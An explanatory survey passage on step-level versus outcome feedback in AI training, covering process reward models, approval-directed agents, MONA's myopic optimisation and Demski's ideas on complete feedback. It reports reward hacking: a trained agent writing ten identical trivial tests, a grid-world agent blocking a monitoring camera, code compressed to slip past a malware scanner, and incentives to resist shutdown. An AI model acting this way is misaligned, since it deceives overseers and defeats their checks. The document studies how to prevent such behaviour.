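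DeepSeek concluded that the benefits of step feedback in training were small compared with the added computation. It gives no figures for this in its discussion of failed attempts, and warns readers not to infer that the approach can't work.

It also found that process reward models are good at ranking finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues had used theirs this way, so the two results are compatible. Ranking doesn't change the model that wrote the solutions, but training on the scores pushes it toward steps that score well, even when the scores are wrong. In *Stop Summation* (2025), for example, one way of training on step scores produced a model that kept writing "thinking" steps instead of committing to a solution.

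DeepSeek also rejected learned outcome reward models for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking, so its complaint is mainly about learned reward models rather than step feedback. It trusted the final answer because a program could check it, and most of the objection wouldn't apply to a program that could check individual steps equally well.

### When every attempt fails

Despite DeepSeek's results, outcome feedback still has a weakness, because the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt at it fails. With 16 attempts and a 5% chance of success on each, this happens 44% of the time.

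*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured how common the problem is. A model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt at 45.6% of the problems in MATH and 82.9% in a harder collection. One pass of outcome training over the data lowered these figures only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

Agrawal and colleagues use a process reward model to score steps only when every attempt at a problem fails. If some attempts succeed and others fail, training relies on the answer check alone. A step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps, so a step earns more when good work follows it. They report that average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks improved by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

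These gains fit the theoretical prediction that step feedback matters most when the learner almost never succeeds. But the method uses the process reward model on harder problems, where the model is least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that its scores matched correctness reasonably well on easier problems, but that it gave low scores to many correct solutions on harder ones.

### Finer credit for agents

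Agents remove one of DeepSeek's difficulties, deciding what counts as a step, because each command typed or link clicked is a step. They worsen another, because it is often unclear whether a step was any good. Zhang points out that the value of a search query, for example, depends on what the search returns. Researchers have moved to agents anyway. Of the 69 papers in Zhang's survey, 40 deal with agents at least in part and 23 deal with reasoning alone.

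One approach is to train a judge that sees information the agent lacks, such as the correct answer. Several recent methods score steps without training a judge, using something the trainers already have.

*VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives step feedback from the final test itself. A test for a flight-booking agent might check that the agent made a booking, stayed within budget and chose the right route. Tests normally combine these checks into one score. VICT keeps them separate and looks for the action that determined the result of each check, then gives that action extra credit or blame. If there isn't enough evidence to link any action to a check, VICT makes no adjustment. In the invoice repair, this could separate the correction at step 12 from the damage at step 15, provided the tests exposed both and someone had built the necessary links between actions and checks.

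In *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026) score an agent's actions by the environment's replies. In a simulated house, "Nothing happens" counts as −1 and a reply beginning "You pick up" counts as +1. A run of useless actions adds a further penalty. These scores raise or lower each step's share of the final reward.

*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) uses the agent's own probabilities to divide the reward among its actions. After an attempt, the method computes the probability of each action twice, first given what the agent had seen at the time, then with the final outcome added to the prompt. Actions that look more likely in hindsight get more of the reward. The method then compares actions taken from the same situation in different attempts. Chakrabarti and Indurthi call the result relevance, because an action that looks plausible in hindsight need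 not have caused the success.

All three groups tested the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Method | ALFWorld, outcome only | ALFWorld, finer credit | WebShop, outcome only | WebShop, finer credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 72.8 | 91.0 | 56.8 | 81.7 |
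| Huo and colleagues | 77.9 | 95.3 | 71.4 | 75.9 |
| Chakrabarti and Indurthi | 77.9 | 96.4 | 71.4 | 79.4 |

The improvements on ALFWorld are large and similar in size. On WebShop, it is hard to tell how much the finer credit contributed, because the rows have different outcome-only scores. Two rows use a score from an earlier paper, which is about 15 points higher than the one Li and colleagues report. That difference is three times the whole gain Huo and colleagues report, so the table can't show which method is best.

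It also overstates how much the newest methods contributed, because older ones had already achieved much of the gain. One older method, which only compares actions taken from the same situation, had reached 90.9% on ALFWorld. Both benchmarks are also narrow, so a higher score on them doesn't make a model the more capable agent overall. Chakrabarti and Indurthi's small specialist outperforms GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model that was given only a prompt and scored 86.0% on ALFWorld and 25.3% on WebShop.

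These methods also redistribute the final reward rather than replace it. If every attempt at a task scores 0, there is nothing to redistribute, so they don't help in the situation that VeriGate addresses. And if an agent reaches its goal by unacceptable means, the actions responsible may receive extra credit because they contributed to success. These methods therefore address the credit assignment problem, but they don't let anyone disapprove of a step that worked.

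### Scoring every possible next token

Distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher", offers much denser feedback. Ordinarily, the student imitates text that the teacher has written. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on solutions from R1, the successor to R1-Zero, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. A model of the same size scored 47.0% when outcome training was applied to it directly. The student also benefited from a much stronger model's knowledge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of denser feedback.

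Imitation has a gap, which is that the student practises on the teacher's text and may later make mistakes that the teacher never made. On-policy distillation closes it by letting the student write. At each position in the student's text, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If *q*(*v*) is the student's probability for token *v* and *p*(*v*) the teacher's, a common measure of the distance between them is

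*D* = Σ *q*(*v*) · ln( *q*(*v*) / *p*(*v*) )

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the student has written "5*x* = 6*x* − 14, so *x* =" and gives the token "14" a probability of 0.6 and "7" a probability of 0.4. The teacher gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The distance is then about 0.56, and training reduces it by making "14" more likely and "7" less likely. The student learns that "7" is a bad continuation even if it wrote "14". A variant that needs less computation scores only the token the student wrote, using ln(*p*/*q*), which is about +0.46 for "14" and −2.08 for "7".

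The full version comes close to full-information feedback, but only along the path the student took. More importantly, the scores measure how likely the teacher would be to write each token, not the reward that token would receive. If the teacher shares a misconception with the student, the scores will all favor it.

A model can be its own teacher if given extra help while scoring, such as the correct answer. Chakrabarti and Indurthi's hindsight probabilities use a similar principle, but they cover only the actions the agent took.

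### Higher scores and sounder reasoning

There is much more evidence that finer feedback raises a model's scores on tasks than that it makes the model's reasoning sounder or its behaviour closer to what people want. A controlled comparison by Lightman and colleagues supports the claim of higher scores when the feedback is used to choose among solutions. Several independent groups have reported evidence for higher scores when it is used in training, though mostly from small models and from tests run by each method's inventors. Finer feedback isn't necessary for high scores when a program can check the answers, since R1-Zero reached them without it.

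Uesato and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on sound reasoning, because they had people read the solutions. When they trained the imitation model further on final answers alone, its wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while faulty reasoning behind correct answers rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, an increase too small to be statistically significant. Their results also suggest that human step labels may be unnecessary for sound reasoning. Among models that learned from no human-written solutions except the five examples, replacing answer checks with the outcome reward model during training cut faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%.

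The other studies offer less evidence. Agrawal and colleagues report better reasoning as well as better accuracy. Lightman and colleagues graded only final answers, so their 78.2% doesn't measure how often the chosen solution was sound throughout. DeepSeek's evidence is about readability. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek trained R1 with an additional reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but the model slightly less accurate.

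Reading solutions also has limits because, as Uesato and colleagues note, the written steps need not represent the computation inside the network. A judge who rewards steps that look correct may improve the explanation without changing how the model finds its answers.

None of these experiments tests whether step feedback prevents the behaviour that worries alignment researchers. Mathematics is a poor test of this because bad steps usually lead to wrong answers, so outcome feedback discourages them too. Uesato and colleagues expect the two kinds of feedback to differ more when outcome feedback rewards misbehaviour, such as when an assistant can raise its satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users. They argue that judging individual actions would remove the incentive to manipulate, but they list this among the motivations for step feedback that experiments have yet to confirm.

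## How approving each action is meant to prevent hidden long-range plans

The idea that judging individual actions could remove the incentive to manipulate people is older than the experiments of Uesato and colleagues. It rests on the claim that if an agent's reward for a step depends only on a judge's opinion of that step, the agent gains nothing from the step's later effects.

Whether this works depends less on how many steps the judge looks at than on what the training algorithm does with the scores.

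### An agent that acts on approval

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed the idea in *Approval directed agents* (2014), using a person named Hugh and a machine named Arthur that works for him. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate every option if he considered it at length, then takes the option with the highest estimate. Hugh rarely has to rate anything, because Arthur predicts his ratings. The imagined Hugh can therefore consult a team of assistants or spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in a fraction of a second.

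A goal-directed agent takes whatever steps lead to its goal. Arthur instead chooses each action by how much he expects Hugh to approve of it, so he has no reason to deceive Hugh on Monday to act freely on Friday, unless he expects Hugh to approve of the deception. Christiano argues that this also makes design mistakes less dangerous. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does sloppy work, and Hugh soon notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, however, has a reason to hide the error, because its owner would correct it.

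Poorly chosen ratings can lead Arthur to risk a disaster. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano suggests that Hugh should either reward only what is sensible given Arthur's knowledge or give disasters a very low rating. If driving onto a collapsing bridge rates −1,000, the expected rating for driving falls to about −9, so Arthur stops.

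Christiano later used the term "act-based" for approval-directed agents, agents that imitate their users, and agents that satisfy their users' short-term preferences. *Corrigibility* (2017) applies the idea to the off switch. An agent with a long-term goal usually has a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't pursue the goal afterwards. An act-based agent switches off because its user would prefer that it did, so nobody has to balance one incentive against another.

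Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, objected to the act-based proposal. He argued that a machine that predicts people might learn that they approve of whatever maximises "utility", get the details of utility slightly wrong, and kill its users as a result. Christiano disagreed because he thought a machine could recognise, as any person can, that people would not approve of actions that kill them. Ryan Carey, commenting on the same essay, found Christiano's view plausible for the kinds of actions people normally take. But a system that searches for the highest rating may find strange actions for which its predictions are wrong.

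Christiano accepted that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users. When Arthur plays chess, he makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if they lose the game.

### From approved actions to approved processes

Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI tools for reasoning, argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) for building process-based rather than outcome-based AI systems. In a process-based system, people break a task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning steps directly. In an outcome-based system, training adjusts the whole system at once to improve the final result.

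People already trust some processes without having seen results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood its parts and the deployment plan, although nobody had launched one before. Trainers could similarly reward an AI business adviser for advice that looks good to a supervisor before anyone acts on it, instead of advice that turned out to be profitable. The supervisor would first evaluate the advice thoroughly with the help of AI tools.

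Ought gives two reasons to prefer evaluating each action. First, some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over several decades, have no usable results to train on. Second, evaluating actions leaves no outcome measure for the system to game. A capable system trained to increase a measure will eventually compromise the sensors or corrupt the institutions behind it if that is easier than doing the job.

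Ought also expected developers to face strong pressure to train on outcomes instead. When a system is made of understandable parts, developers can nearly always improve any one measure of success by training all the parts together, but the parts then stop doing the jobs they were labeled with. DeepSeek's decision to drop step feedback and reward correct answers fits that prediction.

Neither proposal settles how a training algorithm should use the judge's scores. A developer could have the judge score every step and train the agent to maximise the total score. This would still count as step feedback, but the agent would again have a reason to plan for future scores.

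### What MONA changes

In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a training method that rules this out. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". They designed it to prevent one of two kinds of reward hacking:

- In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high score. A chatbot that tells a user what he wants to hear is an example.
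- In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high total, and at least two of its steps are necessary for that total but insufficient on their own.

Multi-step hacks are harder to catch because an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one, or lead to a situation so unfamiliar that people can't judge what happens there.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step *i* to maximise the expected value of

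*r*ᵢ + *γr*ᵢ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + … + *γ*ᵀ⁻ⁱ*r*ᴛ

where *r*ᵢ is the score for that step, *T* is the last step, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives distant scores less weight. Myopic optimisation keeps only the first term, *r*ᵢ, which is the same as setting *γ* to 0.

An agent might write tests for a program and then write the program. A judge checks that the tests are correct but not that they are thorough, so thorough and trivial tests both earn a reward of 0.1. The program then earns 0.4 if the tests are thorough and 0.9 if they are trivial. Ordinary training with *γ* = 1 credits the decision to write thorough tests with 0.5 and the decision to write trivial ones with 1.0, so it teaches the agent to write trivial tests. Myopic training credits both decisions with 0.1, so it does not push the agent toward either choice.

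However, purely myopic training also gives an agent no reason to do useful groundwork. Opening the right file in the invoice repair earns nothing by itself. MONA therefore adds a term *A*ᵢ for the judge's approval, a forecast of how much the action will help later on, and trains each action to maximise

*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ

The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but it gets its foresight from the judge. In a post about the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish between foresight from the reward, which a person chose to give, and foresight from optimisation, which finds whatever sequence of actions scores best. They consider the first much easier to understand and control.

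The agent's performance then depends on how the judge expects it to choose later. In the earlier task, a cautious option always leads to 0.8, and a bold one leads to a choice between 1 and 0. A judge who expects the agent to choose well afterwards rates the bold option 1 and the cautious one 0.8, so the agent takes the bold option and earns 1. A judge who expects a random choice rates the bold option only 0.5, so the agent takes the cautious option and earns 0.8, which is still more than the 0.65 it would average by choosing randomly at both steps.

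Both results are instances of theorems proved by Farquhar and colleagues. If approval equals the expected future score under the best possible policy, myopic training finds a best policy. If approval equals the expected future score under some expert's policy, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. The theorems assume perfect optimisation, and success in them means earning the reward that the trainers specified, which may not be what the trainers wanted.

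### What the agent has an incentive to control

Theorem 3.1 in the paper makes the claim about hidden plans precise, using a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. An action influences the current situation, which influences the current score and the next situation, and so on to the end. By definition, an agent has a "control incentive" over a variable if arrows lead from its action to that variable, and from there to a score that counts for the action.

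According to the theorem, an ordinary agent acting at step *i* has a control incentive over every situation and score from step *i* to the end. A MONA agent has that incentive only over the situation at step *i* and the two parts of that step's score, *r*ᵢ and *A*ᵢ.

The tests that a MONA agent writes still affect the marks its program gets later, so the diagram keeps the arrow from the tests to those marks. But the later marks don't count toward the score for the decision about the tests, so no path runs through them from that decision to its score. The agent therefore gains nothing by setting up a hack, even if it knows how.

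The proof takes only a few lines because it follows almost directly from the diagram, which has no arrow from later events to the approval. If the judge waits to see what happens before giving a score, that arrow exists and the theorem no longer applies. Even when the theorem applies, the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets now, for example by misleading the judge into approving a bad action.

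A control incentive is a property of the training objective, and a trained network may behave differently. Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) explains why short-sighted credit should tend to eliminate manipulation. Suppose one part of a network does slightly worse on one question to make the next question easier. The gain on the next question reinforces every part that helps to answer it, including parts that made no sacrifice. Like the parasites in Holland's learning systems, these parts benefit from the sacrifice and can outgrow the part that made it.

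This protection fails if the same part of the network makes the sacrifice and benefits from it. MONA trains one network on all the steps of a task, so this could happen by accident, although the training doesn't specifically favour it. Demski also warns that his argument doesn't rule out a network with aims of its own, which may give short-sighted answers during training even if its aims aren't short-sighted.

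### Ten copies of the same test

Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA on a version of the test-writing task. The agent, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a short programming problem, wrote ten tests, and then wrote a program to pass them. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

Another copy of the model judged whether each test was valid and correct, but not how much of the problem the tests covered. The program's score was the fraction of the agent's own tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. The researchers measured the programs' true quality with separate tests that were not used in training.

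The model already solved such problems well, which left little for training to improve, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They acknowledge that this change is significant and probably affects how the model explores and learns.

They trained the agent ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA. After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions were writing better programs, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower than the MONA agent's. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of every word in a text, the ordinary agent tested only single words and the empty string, while the MONA agent included whole sentences.

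After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was openly gaming the task. When asked to sort a list of numbers, the MONA agent did so. The ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later in training, the ordinary agent wrote programs that always returned the same value.

The ordinary agent earned higher scores in training but did worse on the separate tests. MONA scored lower in training, as expected, because it doesn't try to maximise the total. Both agents tried the trick with easy tests during training, but only the ordinary agent learned to rely on it.

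Nothing in the MONA agent's training rewarded thorough tests, because the judge ignored coverage. The agent presumably kept writing reasonable tests because it had started out that way and had no incentive to stop. The experiment shows that MONA can avoid teaching a bad habit, but it provides less evidence that MONA would correct one the model already had.

### Judging every step was not enough

Like the MONA agent, the ordinary agent in this experiment received step feedback, with one score for its tests and another for its program. Farquhar and colleagues gave both agents the same judges and scores so that the only difference was whether the second score counted towards the first action.

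Scoring every step doesn't by itself remove the incentive for hidden plans. If training adds up the scores, the agent learns to take steps that look good to the judge and also set up a high score later. Training removes this incentive only if it gives no action credit for later scores.

Complete feedback is about how much the judge evaluates, while myopic optimisation is about which scores count for which action. They can occur separately:

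| | Later scores count for an action | Only its own score counts |
|---|---|---|
| **The judge scores only the end** | Ordinary outcome training | Only the last action gets any training signal |
| **The judge scores every step** | Step feedback with ordinary training, which produced the hack | MONA |

Scoring every possible set of tests wouldn't have helped either, because the trivial sets would still have received full marks for correctness and led to an easy second step. A trainer could avoid the incentive with much less than complete feedback, by judging a random sample of steps and training each one only on its own score.

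Complete feedback and myopic training go well together. Myopic training gives no credit to a step that nobody judges, so the agent has to learn what to do there from judgements of similar steps. In ordinary training, such a step can still earn credit from a good result.

Many training methods that use step feedback also reward a step for what follows it, so they can still encourage long-range plans. In VeriGate, for example, a step's credit includes the scores of all later steps. This makes sense for mathematics, where good later work is evidence of good earlier work. But the success of such methods is no evidence that step feedback prevents long-range hacks.

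In another experiment, an agent that processed loan applications in two steps also learned to hack its reward under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

### Blocking the camera

The two experiments with language models had only two steps each. To study longer plans, Farquhar and colleagues used a toy four-by-four grid world with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole unseen.

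Each box in the hole adds 1 point, and each move subtracts 0.01. An intended solution that takes 10 moves would score 0.90, while a hack that takes 25 would score 1.75. An attempt can last up to 50 moves, which is plenty for the hack.

To calculate approval, the researchers worked out the best policy under a corrected reward, which gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further box. They then scored every action by how well this honest policy would do afterwards. A move that only helps to block the camera wastes time by that standard, so it gets little approval.

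The agent's optimisation horizon, the number of steps whose scores count for an action, could be anything from 1 to 50. With a horizon of 1, which is MONA, the agent did what the designers intended. With long horizons, it learned to block the camera. In a version with a neural network, ordinary training ended with the agent hacking in 91.5% of cases and behaving as intended in 7.7%, according to released data reported in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026). Training with MONA ended with no hacking and with intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases.

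Farquhar and colleagues also started some training runs with a network that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this behaviour in about the time it took to learn the task from scratch. This is evidence that MONA can remove the hack as well as keep the agent from discovering it. But the approval in these runs came from a policy that already had the right answer, so it actively favoured the honest solution, unlike the judge in the test-writing task.

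To imitate the mistakes real judges make, the researchers added random noise to the approval. As the noise increased, the myopic agent solved the task less reliably and needed a longer horizon. Even with a lot of noise, they found a horizon at which the agent did well without hacking. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to get anything done, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

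A usable middle range of horizons exists only if the hack takes more foresight than the task. When the researchers changed the grid so that the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, its horizon could be longer before it began to hack. In practice, a trainer doesn't know how complicated the easiest hack is, so they would have to guess conservatively. Random noise is also a mild test, because a real judge's errors may all favour the same kind of bad action.

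### When approval depends on results

The judge in MONA may put a lot of work into a forecast. Farquhar and colleagues mention prediction markets, thousands of hours of research and explanations from the agent itself. But the judge must not wait for the agent's action to play out and then score the result. Christiano was more permissive and also let the imagined Hugh use hindsight.

This rule excludes most of the easy ways to produce step scores. VICT, for example, works backwards from the final test, and RELACE divides the final reward according to what looks likely in hindsight. Either method would make the approval term depend on results again.

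Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval depends on how an action turns out. In the loan task, they had a separate, frozen model finish the job after the agent's first step, and used the final score as the approval for that step. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later steps, but it learned to slant its first step so that the frozen model would make the highest-scoring decision. Multi-step hacking returned even though the optimisation was still myopic.

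They describe a range of ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the judge arrives at the approval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Predicts how the judge would finish the task, and asks whether the action helps | Very safe, but limits the agent to plans the judge could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Allows plans that the judge can recognise as good but couldn't have made |
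| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | Allows cleverer plans, but the forecaster may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task, in a simulation or in reality, and uses the score | The agent may nudge the judge into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | Prevents only hacks that depend on something the simulation leaves out |
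| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues used the second method in their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases. They left it to others to find where along this range the benefits disappear in realistic tasks.

Small exceptions may be acceptable. A reply below the post recommends showing the judge the immediate effect of each action when an agent operates a computer. A judge who sees which page opened after a click can avoid many silly errors, and the immediate effect of a single click gives little opportunity for a long plan. Strictly speaking, showing the judge this effect restores one of the arrows that the theorem leaves out.

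### What MONA doesn't solve

MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacking. In the test-writing task, an agent could look at its ten tests and write a program that lists the ten expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues saw this happen in some cases, and only their penalty for long programs kept it from being the best strategy. They argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect and usually less harmful, since there is a limit to what an agent can do in one step.

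Whether a judge can understand an action depends on the action's size. A judge can understand a mouse click, but a coding agent can write a long script and run it with a single command, so one action can contain a whole plan. Farquhar and colleagues advise trainers to keep each action small enough to evaluate accurately. They add that this limit may be tight and hard to determine for a very capable agent.

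The second drawback is that MONA can make an agent perform worse. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a mistake and later considered brilliant. A judge would have disapproved of that move, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never learn to play it. The loss is worth accepting only if the trainers don't trust their measure of success. MONA would make a Go program worse, because winning is exactly what the designers want. But in the test-writing task, where the score was misleading, the MONA agent wrote better programs than the ordinary one.

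Approving each action also does not guarantee that an agent will avoid hacks or long-range plans. Choosing the action that looks best to the judge at each step may happen to lead to a hack. An agent might also reason about its own situation and take a single action that commits it to a later plan, although the training gives it no incentive to do so. And a shorter horizon does not always make an agent less effective at pursuing reward. In one small example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

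For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025. Those systems were weak enough, and the stakes low enough, that developers could watch for reward hacking and fix it. They made an exception for cases where even rare, well-disguised failures would be unacceptable and monitoring wasn't reliable enough to catch them. They also warned that ordinary training against a monitor can make matters worse. For example, if a program scans an agent's outgoing code for malware, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. With MONA, compressing the code would earn no reward unless the judge saw a use for it, so the judge would not have to anticipate the trick.

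### Learning to approve

The camera experiment used a perfect judge with controlled amounts of noise added, but nobody has such a judge for a real task. In a March 2026 preprint, Heath, an independent researcher, used a learned judge instead. He trained one model to predict from a single action whether the attempt would end as intended, and another to predict whether it would end in a hack. The action's approval was the difference between the two predictions.

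None of these agents hacked as heavily as agents do under ordinary training. The best of them never hacked, but it failed at the task most of the time. It did what the designers intended in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% for the agent with the perfect judge.

The absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that can barely push a box into a hole is unlikely to manage a more complicated trick. The agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath attributes the poor performance to insufficient training and presents the runs as pilots.

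His judge also differs from MONA because it has to learn from examples that someone has recognised as hacks, whereas MONA's original aim was to prevent hacks that nobody can recognise. A harder test would train the judge only on people's forecasts of which actions seem useful, then train the agent until it is good at the task.

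## Why judging actions leaves bad hypotheses standing

An agent can do the right thing for several different reasons, and a score for the action rewards all of them equally. Demski built his 2024 account of complete feedback around this problem. In his account, trainers can also judge the hypotheses inside a system. By that standard, scoring every action is still partial feedback.

### A thousand perfect scores

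Suppose the coding agent has two hypotheses about what it should do. The intended rule, "do what the trainers intended", starts with a probability of 0.6, and the reward rule, "do whatever earns a reward", starts with 0.4. A judge then scores 1,000 actions, and both rules predict every score correctly.

Bayes' theorem multiplies each rule's probability by the probability that the rule gave to what actually happened, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Both rules gave the actual scores a probability of 1, so the intended rule ends up at

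0.6 × 1¹⁰⁰⁰ / (0.6 × 1¹⁰⁰⁰ + 0.4 × 1¹⁰⁰⁰) = 0.6

Another million scores would change nothing. Neither would scores for the options the agent turned down, as long as both rules predict those too.

Trainers can look for situations where the rules lead to different actions, and this works against a narrow rule such as "make the tests pass". They can set a task where the agent could pass by deleting a test, and mark it down if it does. This doesn't eliminate the reward rule, because an agent following it will leave tests alone once deleting them stops earning a reward. The agent will likewise avoid any other action it expects to be punished for.

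Judges also make mistakes, which is worse, because predictable mistakes favour the reward rule. Suppose each rule allows a 1% chance that a score will surprise it. After 999 scores that both rules expected, the judge approves a broken function because it has neat, professional comments. The reward rule had picked up this judge's weakness for neat comments and gave the approval a probability of 0.99. The intended rule gave it 0.01 and falls to

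0.6 × 0.01 / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.99) ≈ 0.015

The 999 earlier scores cancel out, so they offer no protection. Demski's 2020 research agenda, *Learning Normativity*, assumes such mistakes will happen. If people label examples of good and bad behaviour, some labels will be wrong, and he thinks every other type of feedback will contain errors too.

A single judgement about the rules themselves can separate them where 1,000 scores for actions could not. If a trainer inspects the reward rule, dislikes it and cuts its weight to a tenth of its value, the weights become 0.6 and 0.04, and the intended rule's share of the total rises to 0.6 / 0.64, or about 0.94. The inspection is the hard part, because the trainer has to be able to find the rule and understand it.

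### What counts as a bridge

Demski analyzed a version of this problem years earlier in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, using a case where people teach a system to build bridges by showing it examples.

In the simplest design, the system learns to tell from its camera images whether someone has built a bridge. It can then pass this test by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. The trainers can add examples with a television in front of the camera and label them "not a bridge", but they can't think of every trick in advance, and the system keeps getting smarter.

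A better design first learns a model of the physical world, then learns which situations in that model count as building a bridge. This system might reject an unfamiliar trick because it doesn't involve a bridge. But people labelled the training examples, so the hypothesis that "building a bridge" means "a situation that people labelled as building a bridge" will always fit those examples at least as well as the intended meaning. More counterexamples can't help, because ruling out this hypothesis would require an example that people labelled both as building a bridge and as not building one.

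Demski suggested letting people give feedback on the hypotheses. He wasn't sure how this should work, but in one version people classify made-up examples, including bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. These count as bridges under the intended hypothesis but not under the hypothesis about labels. This approach requires the system to explain its learned model of the world in terms people understand, which is itself a large problem.

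*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, a paper in *AI Magazine*, reaches a similar conclusion about an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. If people send the agent a large reward to show that something in the world pleases them, it has to work out what pleased them. It may conclude that it was the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this. An agent that concludes this has a reason to take control of its own reward, which alignment researchers call wireheading.

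One reader of Demski's essays thought that this picture misdescribes reinforcement learning. Rewards strengthen whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and the network need not contain any theory about where rewards come from. An agent might therefore acquire good values early. For example, if it comes to care about making diamonds before it learns that it is in training, later rewards may barely change its values.

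Demski replied that he doesn't assume agents want reward by definition. He argued that training can't rule out a model that correctly tracks the source of the rewards, because no reward can count against it. He also doubted, with low confidence, that the order of lessons matters much. He thought it closer to the truth that deep networks contain all the hypotheses from the beginning, though this might hold more for language models than for some reinforcement learning systems. If he is wrong about the order, trainers can favour good hypotheses in a way that the calculation with 0.6 and 0.4 leaves out.

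### A market in beliefs

Demski states his 2024 proposal in terms of logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or refuted. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues developed it in *Logical Induction* (2016) to fill a gap in probability theory. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, and the laws of probability require anyone to be at least as sure of a statement as of anything that implies it. A perfect Bayesian would therefore have to be as certain about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2, but someone who hasn't calculated the digit can't be that certain.

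The theory treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A slow theorem prover adds to the list of proven statements every day. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) defines a trader as a sequence of daily strategies, each turning that day's prices into buy and sell orders.

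The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit its prices, which would mean that the trader's possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The definition considers only traders whose orders a computer can work out reasonably fast (in polynomial time), because a trader with unlimited computing time could run the theorem prover far ahead of the market and bet on what it had already proved.

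Suppose that late digits of π are too hard for any of these traders to predict, and that the market charged 15 cents for "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" for every very large *n*. A trader could sell one share for each digit, collecting 15 cents every time and paying out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents per share forever. A logical inductor's prices can't be exploited this way, so they must approach 10 cents for such statements. If a fast trader could predict the digits, the prices would have to approach $1 when the digit is a 7 and $0 when it isn't. If a price kept swinging up and down, a trader could buy low and sell high without end, so every price must eventually settle.

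Each trader represents a hypothesis. A trader that bets on a real pattern makes money and gains influence over the prices, while one that bets on an imaginary pattern goes broke. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable reasoner of this kind exists for any theorem prover. In the longer paper, they acknowledge that the algorithm wastes resources, makes no decisions and offers guarantees that may take extremely long to have any effect. It won't be used to run a coding agent, but it is useful here because its hypotheses are separate objects that a trainer could, in principle, access.

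### Inserting a trader

In Demski's proposal, feedback is complete if the trainer can insert any trader into the market. With partial feedback, the trainer can settle only some statements, and the system builds hidden hypotheses to predict those. Reinforcement learning is his main example of partial feedback, because the system observes only rewards and sensory data.

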